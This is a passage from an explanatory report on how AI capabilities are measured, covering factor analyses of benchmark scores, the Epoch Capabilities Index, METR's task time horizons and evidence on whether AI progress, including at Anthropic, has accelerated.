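Burnell and colleagues named their three factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, and concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic". With only 29 models, the three factors fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second analysis with a method better suited to small samples produced nearly the same groups of tasks.

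Ilić and Gignac started from a theory of human intelligence and expected four separate abilities under a general one. Neither that structure nor a single factor fit the data, but a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading did. The average correlation between models' scores on different tests was 0.73, well above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people's scores on different mental tests. Some of this difference comes from test length. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain less noise, and noise lowers correlations. Among the six tests with about 50 questions or fewer, the average fell to 0.63. Ilić and Gignac also note that their tests were narrower than a full human battery and included no spatial tasks.

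In the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, all ten benchmarks had loadings above 0.76, so each shares at least 58% of its variance with the common factor. They also gave models a visual puzzle test in the style of Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which figure completes a pattern. Scores on the image version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with at most ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Still, a general factor covers only the kinds of test included in the analysis.

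Hardy and colleagues had each model's answers to individual questions, so they could check whether questions from the same benchmark belong together. They compared six possible structures and preferred the one with a general factor plus a factor for each benchmark. This structure predicted which held-back answers were correct somewhat better than a single factor did (0.95 against 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But some flexible structures still fitted well after they shuffled the questions between benchmarks, so a benchmark's label explains only part of what its questions have in common beyond the general factor.

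### Why the studies disagree

Studies have reported one, three and five factors. Most of this disagreement comes from differences in the tests and models they sampled, and some of it is only a difference in how they describe their results.

Burnell and colleagues found a separate language modelling factor because HELM included tasks that measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and answer questions, correlated negatively with this factor (−0.50) and positively with reasoning (0.44). Suites like the Intelligence Index don't test raw text prediction, so this split can't appear in their results. By contrast, nine of Ilić and Gignac's tests were sets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The three that tested knowledge (law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts) correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Tests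 this similar in form will produce a strong general factor almost regardless of their subjects.

The range of models matters just as much. Suppose each score is the sum of a general ability and an unrelated strength in that one domain. If general ability varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points and the domain strength with one of 5, two domains correlate at

10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.80

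If the sample includes only frontier models, whose general ability varies by only 3 points, the same tests correlate at 9 / (9 + 25), or about 0.26. The correlation is lower only because the models are closer in ability. A leaderboard with everything from tiny experimental models to large ones will therefore show a stronger general factor than a comparison of the ten best.

Researchers also differ in how they decide on the number of factors. Parallel analysis counts a factor only if it is larger than chance would produce, and this threshold falls as the sample grows. It supported five factors in Kearns' data on 4,395 models and one in Haznitrama and colleagues' data on 156. The larger sample may simply have made weaker factors detectable.

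Finally, finding several factors doesn't rule out a general one. The three factors that Burnell and colleagues found correlate with each other. Comprehension has a correlation of 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning. If language modelling and reasoning were related only through comprehension, their correlation would be 0.43 × 0.51, or about 0.22, which is the value the study reports. One general factor, nearly identical to comprehension, would therefore account for all three correlations. With only 29 models, though, the match may be a coincidence.

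#### A component with 95% of the variance

A component that explains a very large share of the variance deserves extra suspicion. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that a single component explains 95.25% of the variance in the scores of 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. All the tasks come from one domain, so the result can't show that scores in different domains move together.

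The component may not even reflect the strength of the models. The analysis standardised the columns of a "23 × 10" matrix, which suggests that the tasks were the rows and the models were the columns. If so, standardising gave every model the same average and spread, which removed differences in overall strength. The component would then show that tasks that are hard for one model are hard for the others. That is a reasonable finding, but it doesn't show whether models' scores in different domains move together. In Hardy and colleagues' data, too, differences in difficulty between benchmarks were the largest source of variation in scores (43%).

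### How mixing old and new models creates agreement

Suppose six models take a coding test and a mathematics test. Three are several years old and three are new:

| Model | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 30 | 44 |
| Old 2 | 32 | 42 |
| Old 3 | 34 | 40 |
| New 1 | 80 | 94 |
| New 2 | 82 | 92 |
| New 3 | 84 | 90 |

Within each generation, models with higher coding scores have lower mathematics scores, with a correlation of exactly −1. Across all six models, the ordinary correlation is about 0.99 because the 50-point jump between generations is much larger than the differences within them. A principal component analysis would assign 99.6% of the variance to a first component with positive weights on both domains, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a general ability.

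A rank correlation is less sensitive to the size of the jump, and it is 0.54 for the six models. But it rises as more generations are added to the sample, reaching 0.93 with five generations built in the same way. So using ranks, as Epoch AI did, doesn't solve the problem.

The pooled figure would badly mislead someone choosing between the new models. The better coder is also the better mathematician in nine of the 15 possible pairs of models, but all nine combine an old model with a new one. In the six pairs from the same generation, the better coder is never the better mathematician.

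Real data are less extreme but have the same structure. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its scores have more room to disagree with those on other benchmarks. Epoch AI adds that current models differ on METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, even though both correlate highly with other benchmarks. The median correlation of 0.73 is not corrected for the range of models covered.

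### What remains after correction

Comparing only models released around the same time avoids the problem but usually leaves a small sample. To keep all their models, researchers can instead estimate how each test's scores rise with release date, subtract that trend, and correlate the remainders. For the six invented models, this means subtracting each generation's average. Old 1 scores 2 points below its generation's average in coding and 2 above it in mathematics, Old 3 does the reverse, and the correlation is again −1.

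#### Release date

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied this correction to benchmarks that include tests of economically valuable work. It found three factors, and a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the largest one (R² = 0.505). Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the tests from 74.5% to 59.6%, but it was still the largest factor, and the tests of economically valuable work still depended mainly on it.

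A drop of 14.9 points in the first factor's share is consistent with an R² of one half. If the correction removed half of the first factor's variance and left the other two factors unchanged, the first factor's share would fall to about 59%. The date can therefore account for much more of the general factor than the drop in that factor's share suggests.

The size of the drop depends on what counts as a model. It was 14.9 points when the same model could appear several times at different settings, and 24.1 points when each base model counted once. The study had set a minimum drop in advance, which its main analysis narrowly missed and two alternative analyses met. For 58 models with known training compute (the total calculation used in training), correcting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, but correcting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3. *One Capability or Many?*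 suggests that the effects of date and compute overlap, since newer models are also larger. Overlap can't fully explain the smaller drop, because removing both effects must take out at least as much variance as removing one. Correcting for compute as well may have removed proportionally more variance from the smaller factors than from the first, which would raise the first factor's share again.

#### Model size

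Kearns made a similar correction for the number of parameters, which is public for the open-weight models on his leaderboard. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so a general factor could be little more than a measure of size. He fitted an S-shaped curve of score against size for each of the 19 tasks and correlated what the curves left unexplained. The average rank correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negative. Of two models picked at random, the one that did better on one task also did better on another about 73% of the time before the correction and 67% after it.

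Kearns also argues that including size in the factor model removes the dominant factor, but converting scores to log-odds seems to have split it. In a model with neither size nor the conversion, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. His full model, which includes both, had two large factors with 41% and 36%, and a version with only the conversion gave 41% and 37%. The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 is therefore better evidence of what size contributes.

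#### Related models

Many entries on a public leaderboard are light modifications of the same few base models. A hundred variants of two models contain little more information than the two originals, and scores from two models always fit a straight line, whether or not the domains are related. Hardy and colleagues call this problem "pseudo-replication". It makes a sample look more informative than it is and biases the result toward the model families with the most variants.

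Ilić and Gignac dealt with this by deleting near-duplicates. They cut 3,862 models to 2,415, and then made two smaller samples of 1,599 and 591 by comparing names and parameter counts. All three samples gave very similar results, so obvious copies don't explain the general factor they found. But names are a crude guide to ancestry, so two variants with different names could both remain in the smallest sample.

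Hardy and colleagues kept all the models and estimated the effects of size, contributor and type of tuning together. Size had a strong and stable effect on the general factor, which all six benchmarks share. It had a smaller effect on the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and little or none on the factors specific to the other five. Larger models therefore scored higher on most of these benchmarks mainly because they were stronger on the general factor.

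Tuning had less uniform effects. Models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the part of performance specific to an instruction-following test, and tended to do worse on the part specific to MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The gain was consistent across the repeated analyses, but the loss was less so. This is evidence that developers can make scores in different domains diverge, even where a general factor dominates.

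The corrections matter most at the top of a ranking. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by their estimate of the general factor, the new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the original leaderboard. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% remained in the top 1%.

#### How much to correct

Newer and larger models may do better in every domain because they have more general ability. If so, controlling for date or size removes some of that ability along with the distortion. Controlling for date is therefore a mistake when the question is whether progress over the years has been broad, because that question is about the joint rise in scores, but it is necessary for judging whether the best current coding model is also likely to be the best at mathematics.

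For that second purpose, the corrected correlation of about 0.5 means that a strong coding model will probably do well in mathematics, but it is too weak for a coding score to replace a mathematics test. The figure comes from parts of one benchmark and from open-weight models, many of them small. Among current frontier models, the narrower range of ability and the noise in nearly saturated tests would lower the correlation.

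The correlation between scores in different domains is also hard to measure. If ten frontier models' scores in two domains had a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.9. Researchers can add more tests to reduce the noise in each model's score, but only a handful of companies release frontier models, so the sample stays small.

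## Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The record score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and it has risen faster since 2024 than before. This is good evidence that the best models keep improving on the benchmarks as a whole, but much weaker evidence that they are improving in every domain, because the calculation gives each model only one level of ability.

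### Joining tests through shared models

Few tests stay useful long enough to compare GPT-4 with the models of 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI, which joins short-lived tests through the models that took more than one of them. It uses the logistic curve introduced earlier, written σ here, with a capability C for each model m and a difficulty D and slope α for each benchmark b:

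score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

If a benchmark has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150 (invented numbers), a model with a capability of 140 scores about 27% on it, a model at 150 scores 50%, and a model at 165 scores about 82%.

An older test might have the same slope and a difficulty of 130. An early model scores 50% on the old test, so its capability is 130. A later model scores 88% on the old test, so its capability is about 150. It scores 50% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is also 150. A third model takes only the new test and scores 82%, so its capability is 165. It is 35 points above the first model, although the two never took the same test.

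The whole comparison depends on the middle model. If it had scored 92% on the old test instead of 88%, its estimated capability would be about 154, and the estimates for the new test and the third model would rise by the same amount. When tests share many models, such errors partly cancel out, so Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer results. They kept 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, which cover about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then searched by computer for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones, with about five scores for each number they estimated. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

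The estimates are least reliable at the top of the scale. Hardly any model scores well on the newest tests yet, so most of the data come from the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think this makes the hardest benchmarks look harder than they are. The problem extends beyond this index. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

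### Where 130 and 150 come from

The formula alone doesn't determine the numbers on the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. So somebody has to choose a starting point and a unit, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

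On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, these two models had capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65. One unit on that scale therefore corresponds to about 24 ECI points. The ECI has no maximum and no natural zero, so a model at 165 isn't 10% more capable than a model at 150. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can slightly change an old model's score even if nobody has tested it again. Scores from different editions may therefore differ by a few tenths of a point or more.

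### The trend since GPT-4

These are some of Epoch AI's published estimates for models that set a record at release, either overall or among reasoning or non-reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 |
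| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The intervals are too wide to rank the leading models with much confidence. The interval for Claude Fable 5 spans as many points as the record gains in five or six months at the recent rate, and it includes the estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

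Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the trend by fitting two straight lines and estimating from the data where they meet. They found a break in April 2024. The record rose by 0.352 of their units per year (roughly 8 ECI points) before that date and by 0.689 per year (roughly 16 ECI points) after it, which is 1.95 times as fast.

When Ho and colleagues ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one in 38% of cases on average. The estimated factor of 1.95 is also just below the threshold of 2 they had set. The date of the acceleration is based on a handful of record-setting models, and it falls several months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are the usual explanation for the faster growth. GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.4 points higher than GPT-4 after 13 months, so part of the contrast in growth rates comes from a slow year after an unusually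 strong model. But the interval for GPT-4's score spans more than 9 points, so it is unclear how slow that year was.

A later analysis strengthens the evidence for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to early models' results and checked how well each predicted later ones. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on the ECI, on METR's measure of how long a task models can complete, and on an index of mathematics tests. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data don't show whether growth is now steady or still speeding up.

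The fourth measure, based on WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. This test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on training models to work under such limits. However, the data include only about a year of models without reasoning, so a change could easily go unnoticed. Epoch AI also warns that the three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. The speed-up may be smaller where answers are harder to check.

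### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the newsletter writer Todd suspects that AECI gives a lot of weight to agentic coding and thinks it probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks.

METR researchers worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to find out whether its models were improving faster. In November they reported that AECI scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, according to the report as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause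 the current acceleration, and guesses that about 80% of it comes from using AI in research.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a post on a little-known news site, reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses. With models from all developers included, it was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

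Epoch AI's public figures show how much such ratios depend on where the data is split. The record rose 12.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, and 18.2 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5, which is 1.4 times as fast. But if the split is at GPT-5, released two months earlier, the rates are 14.8 and 14.9, so there is almost no acceleration. These rates use only the first and last model of each period, so they are cruder than METR's estimate, but they show why a single year of data can't settle whether progress has accelerated.

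#### A steeper slope or a jump

The estimate for Anthropic also depends on unreleased models. An earlier company document gave a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes these models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). From the public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when it introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise rose at the old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that this was a valid reading but considers it untenable once the unreleased models are included.

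The forum user dprkay (2026) offers a reading in between. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matches the data quite well. The redrawn graphs are informal work, done with the help of an AI model. The distinction between a jump and a steeper slope matters for forecasts because a jump raises scores once, while a steeper slope makes each year's gain larger.

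Outsiders can't easily decide between these readings. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

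METR also cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. Even if the figure of 1.9 is exactly right, it describes one company's progress on well-specified tasks and doesn't show that progress in every domain has nearly doubled.

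### What one number can hide

The formula gives each model a single capability, so it can't represent a model that is better than another at coding but worse at mathematics. If model A has a higher capability than model B, its predicted score is higher on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't follow this pattern, but they chose the assumption to see how well the simplest version would work.

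The predictions are fairly accurate. On average, the predicted scores account for 71% of the variation in the actual ones for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for benchmarks with more than 40. Much of this accuracy comes from comparing models of different ages, which also inflates correlations between domains. Ho and colleagues also seem to have tested the predictions on the same scores they used to fit the curves, which is an easier test than predicting new ones.

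The prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted, and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google were training their models for different things.

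A steady rise in the index can even hide a domain where models have stopped improving. Suppose that four tests in four domains all have a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, and that a model scores 50% on each. Its successor is 20 points more capable on the index's scale in three domains, where it scores 88%, and no more capable in the fourth, where it still scores 50%. A single capability of 163 fits these four scores best, and it predicts their average, 79%, on every test. The index therefore rises by 13 points even though the successor didn't improve on a quarter of the suite.

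A reader could still notice the problem by comparing the predicted score on the fourth test, 79%, with the actual 50%. But if successive models failed to improve on that test, the fitting procedure would give it a shallower slope, and the mismatch would shrink. Checking whether every domain is advancing requires looking at the scores in each one, as in the earlier table of ten benchmarks.

#### The choice of tests

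The index also depends on how many tests each domain contributes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark in two would double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Their collection probably leans toward mathematics and reasoning, so progress in those domains counts for more. Adding new kinds of tests also changes what the index measures. GPT-4's score of 126 comes largely from answering questions, while part of newer models' scores comes from long tasks with tools, so the 36-point gain since GPT-4 combines two partly different abilities.

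Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering, but they can't show which field is ahead because Epoch scales each index to the same level as the general one. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with 160 overall, so it is good at mathematics relative to other models.

The mathematics index in Epoch AI's report on acceleration has a similar limitation. Epoch AI also fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on this index, so it rises 20 points between those models however much they differ in mathematics. Comparing that rise with the rise in the general index therefore can't show which improved faster. The index can still be used to check whether progress within mathematics has sped up, because the choice of anchors doesn't affect the ratio between an earlier slope and a later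 one.

### Are the units real?

Epoch AI intends the ECI to be linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, disputes this, arguing that test scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. IQ has the same weakness. Nobody can show that the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as that from 130 to 145, because the test makers' statistical assumptions set the size of the steps.

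In the ECI, the logistic curve determines how far apart models are on the scale. Suppose three models come out a year apart and score 50%, 90% and 99% on the same test. On the logistic curve, the second step is 9% larger than the first, so progress is speeding up slightly. The cumulative normal curve, another common S-shape, has thinner tails, which make the second step 18% smaller than the first, so progress is slowing down. These scores alone are not enough to tell which curve is right.

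This matters less in the real index than the example suggests. Each model is scored on several tests, and most of the information comes from scores that are not close to 0 or 100%. According to the essay, another curve would change details but leave the broad picture much the same. Even replacing every ECI value with the model's rank would produce a similar chart, since the two have a correlation of about 0.97.

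Its more serious objection is that benchmarks and models develop together, since test makers choose tasks that separate the leading models and developers then train for those tasks. Raw scores can then keep rising quickly even if the models are improving slowly. The formula can correct for this by estimating a slope for every test, but only by assuming that all the tests have curves of exactly the same shape. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. dprkay likewise wonders whether the index tends to form straight lines because test makers react to progress.

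The essay applies this argument to the acceleration of 2024, which appears both in the ECI and in METR's estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete. If both depend on tests that people designed around current models, the same distortion could have produced the acceleration in both, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation.

This error is possible but has not been demonstrated, and it would affect some claims much more than others. The claim that Claude Fable 5 is more capable than GPT-4 at the kinds of tasks in the index requires only that the scale rank the two models correctly, and the 36-point gap between them is far larger than the uncertainty in either score. The claim that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before requires equal units along the whole scale. Anyone who relies on it should check whether it holds with a different curve and a different set of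 tests.

### Four abilities instead of one

People are a hard case for a single scale. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on the science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single order of test-takers fits both results. An extension of the ECI from late August 2026 therefore gives every test-taker four abilities. It also includes nine tiers of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the models. The predicted score becomes

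score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

where g is the score from guessing, the four θ values are the abilities, each a shows how much the test depends on that ability, and d is the test's difficulty. A strong ability can make up for a weak one, and two models can now rank differently on different tests.

The statistical procedure finds the four abilities without being told what they are. The researchers then named each after the tests that depend on it most:

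| Ability | Typical tests | The best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-2 and other abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | Probably above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-bench Pro and other long tasks | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, since no frontier model has taken the tests that define it best |

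Whether models have overtaken people therefore depends on the ability, which a single index could not show. Their lead in science also needs careful reading, because GPQA Diamond rewards knowing a lot about many specialised fields, which is only part of doing science. The best model in the data scored 94.6% on it and experts in the relevant field scored 81.2%, but skilled generalists scored 22%, below the 25% they would get by guessing.

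Four abilities predicted left-out scores much better than one, which is evidence that test-takers differ along more than one dimension. Part of the improvement may come from including people, whose strengths are very different from the models'. The better prediction doesn't show that there are exactly four abilities or that these are the right ones. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and tests have scores, and without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities.

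To get a stable answer, the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and assumed that each new model in a family was likely to improve on the one before. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human tiers differently. In those four runs, the best models were still worse than average people on the abstract puzzles, but were about to overtake every human tier on agentic tasks.

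The second assumption limits what the four-way version can show about consistent improvement. Where a model has enough results, they can outweigh the assumption. Where results are missing, the model's estimated ability rises largely because the researchers expected it to. Recent models lack results on the older question-answering tests, so a rising line for that ability would be no evidence that models are still improving at it. Running those tests on current models would fix this, and would also provide more of the shared results needed to connect 2023 with 2026 in the single index.

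## Measuring longer tasks carried out by agents

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no unit for comparing the pace of progress in coding and computer use. METR's 50% time horizon uses human working time as the unit, measuring how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Up to 2025, models were improving in every domain METR compared, but the rates were only loosely similar, even excluding self-driving, where progress was much slower. For most domains, METR estimated that the horizon doubled every two to six months, which corresponds to between 64-fold and fourfold growth in a year.

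### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, suggests that agents struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps. If so, the length of a task should predict whether an agent can do it.

METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people usually attempt each task. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

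Each model then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the results. A program decides whether each attempt succeeded. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the ECI, but its measure of difficulty is the logarithm of human time:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

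Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. On METR's first suite the slope averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of task length divided the odds of success by about 1.8 (e to the power 0.6).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.6, or 2.3, doublings shorter than 4 hours, which is about 48 minutes. The same curve predicts 35% success on 8-hour tasks and 23% on 16-hour tasks.

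A model with a 4-hour horizon therefore can't be relied on for every job shorter than 4 hours. If a job needs 99% reliability, the curve gives a limit of about 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it has far too few tasks to measure them. One of the method's main authors estimates, in a note for METR, that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, because if 2% of them were impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length.

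Figures for other success rates also depend on the shape of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that if a task is a chain of steps, each with the same chance of failure, the success rate falls exponentially with the task's length. An exponential curve that passes through 50% at 4 hours gives an 80% horizon of 77 minutes instead of 48, and a 6% success rate on 16-hour tasks instead of 23%.

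The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work unattended, as people often assume. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of a little over two hours on the first suite. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

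### The trend in software tasks

METR's first suite had 170 tasks, which take people between one second and 16 hours. In January 2026 METR replaced it with version 1.1, which has more long tasks, and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The ranges in brackets show the uncertainty:

| | First version (2025) | Version 1.1 (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
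| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with the old results for models before 2023 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes (28–94) | 60 minutes (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
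| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110–1,268) | 320 minutes (170–729) |

In both versions, horizons have grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period. A horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at the long-run rate and 17-fold at the fastest rate in the table.

How much faster depends on the tasks. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times on the first version and 6.5 times on version 1.1. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It also changed the software that runs the tests, which had a smaller effect. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so its current figures differ somewhat from those in the table.

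The horizon of any one model is uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 4.5 on version 1.1 spans 2.1 doublings, or about nine months of progress at the rate since 2023. Its estimate on the first version was 4 hours 49 minutes, and in the METR note the author wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but he still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

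He trusts the long-run trend more, and METR has used it to estimate when models will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That is five doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. Five doublings take 32 months at the 196-day rate and 15 months at the 89-day rate, so the forecast depends heavily on which period's trend the forecaster extends.

#### Running out of long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the expanded suite, version 1.1, as nearly saturated. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A chart in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours. With a slope of 0.6, its 50% horizon would be about 20 hours, which is outside the reliable range.

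METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five difficult tasks before its release in September. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible (METR, 2026). Five tasks can show whether a model does better than its predecessors on those tasks, but they are too few to estimate a time horizon.

Other analysts have used the ECI to extend the trend. Naam notes that the 80% horizon doubled with about every five ECI points among the models METR measured. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that means a doubling every 4.3 months, the same as METR's rate since 2023. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the five-point rule comes from METR's own measurements. Todd applied a similar conversion to Anthropic's version of the index and estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That estimate assumes the relation still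 holds for tasks much longer than those used to establish it.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, with a new suite that adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models do worse on tasks that need judgment than on coding. The growth has therefore continued on longer tasks, at least where a program can check the result.

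### Horizons in other domains

All of these tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. To find out whether other domains were improving at the same pace, METR looked in 2025 for existing benchmarks with public scores and some indication of how long the tasks take people. The levels in this table are from that year:

| Domain | Benchmark | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Basis of the estimate |
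|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research | METR's first suite | about 100 minutes | about 4 months | METR timed people on most tasks and estimated about 24 of 170 |
| Software repairs | SWE-bench Verified | 30 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | Estimates of the time an engineer who knows the code would need |
| Programming contests | LiveCodeBench | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months | Separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems |
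| Contest mathematics | Mock AIME | 50 to over 200 minutes | about 3 months | Division of the exam's 180 minutes among its 15 questions |
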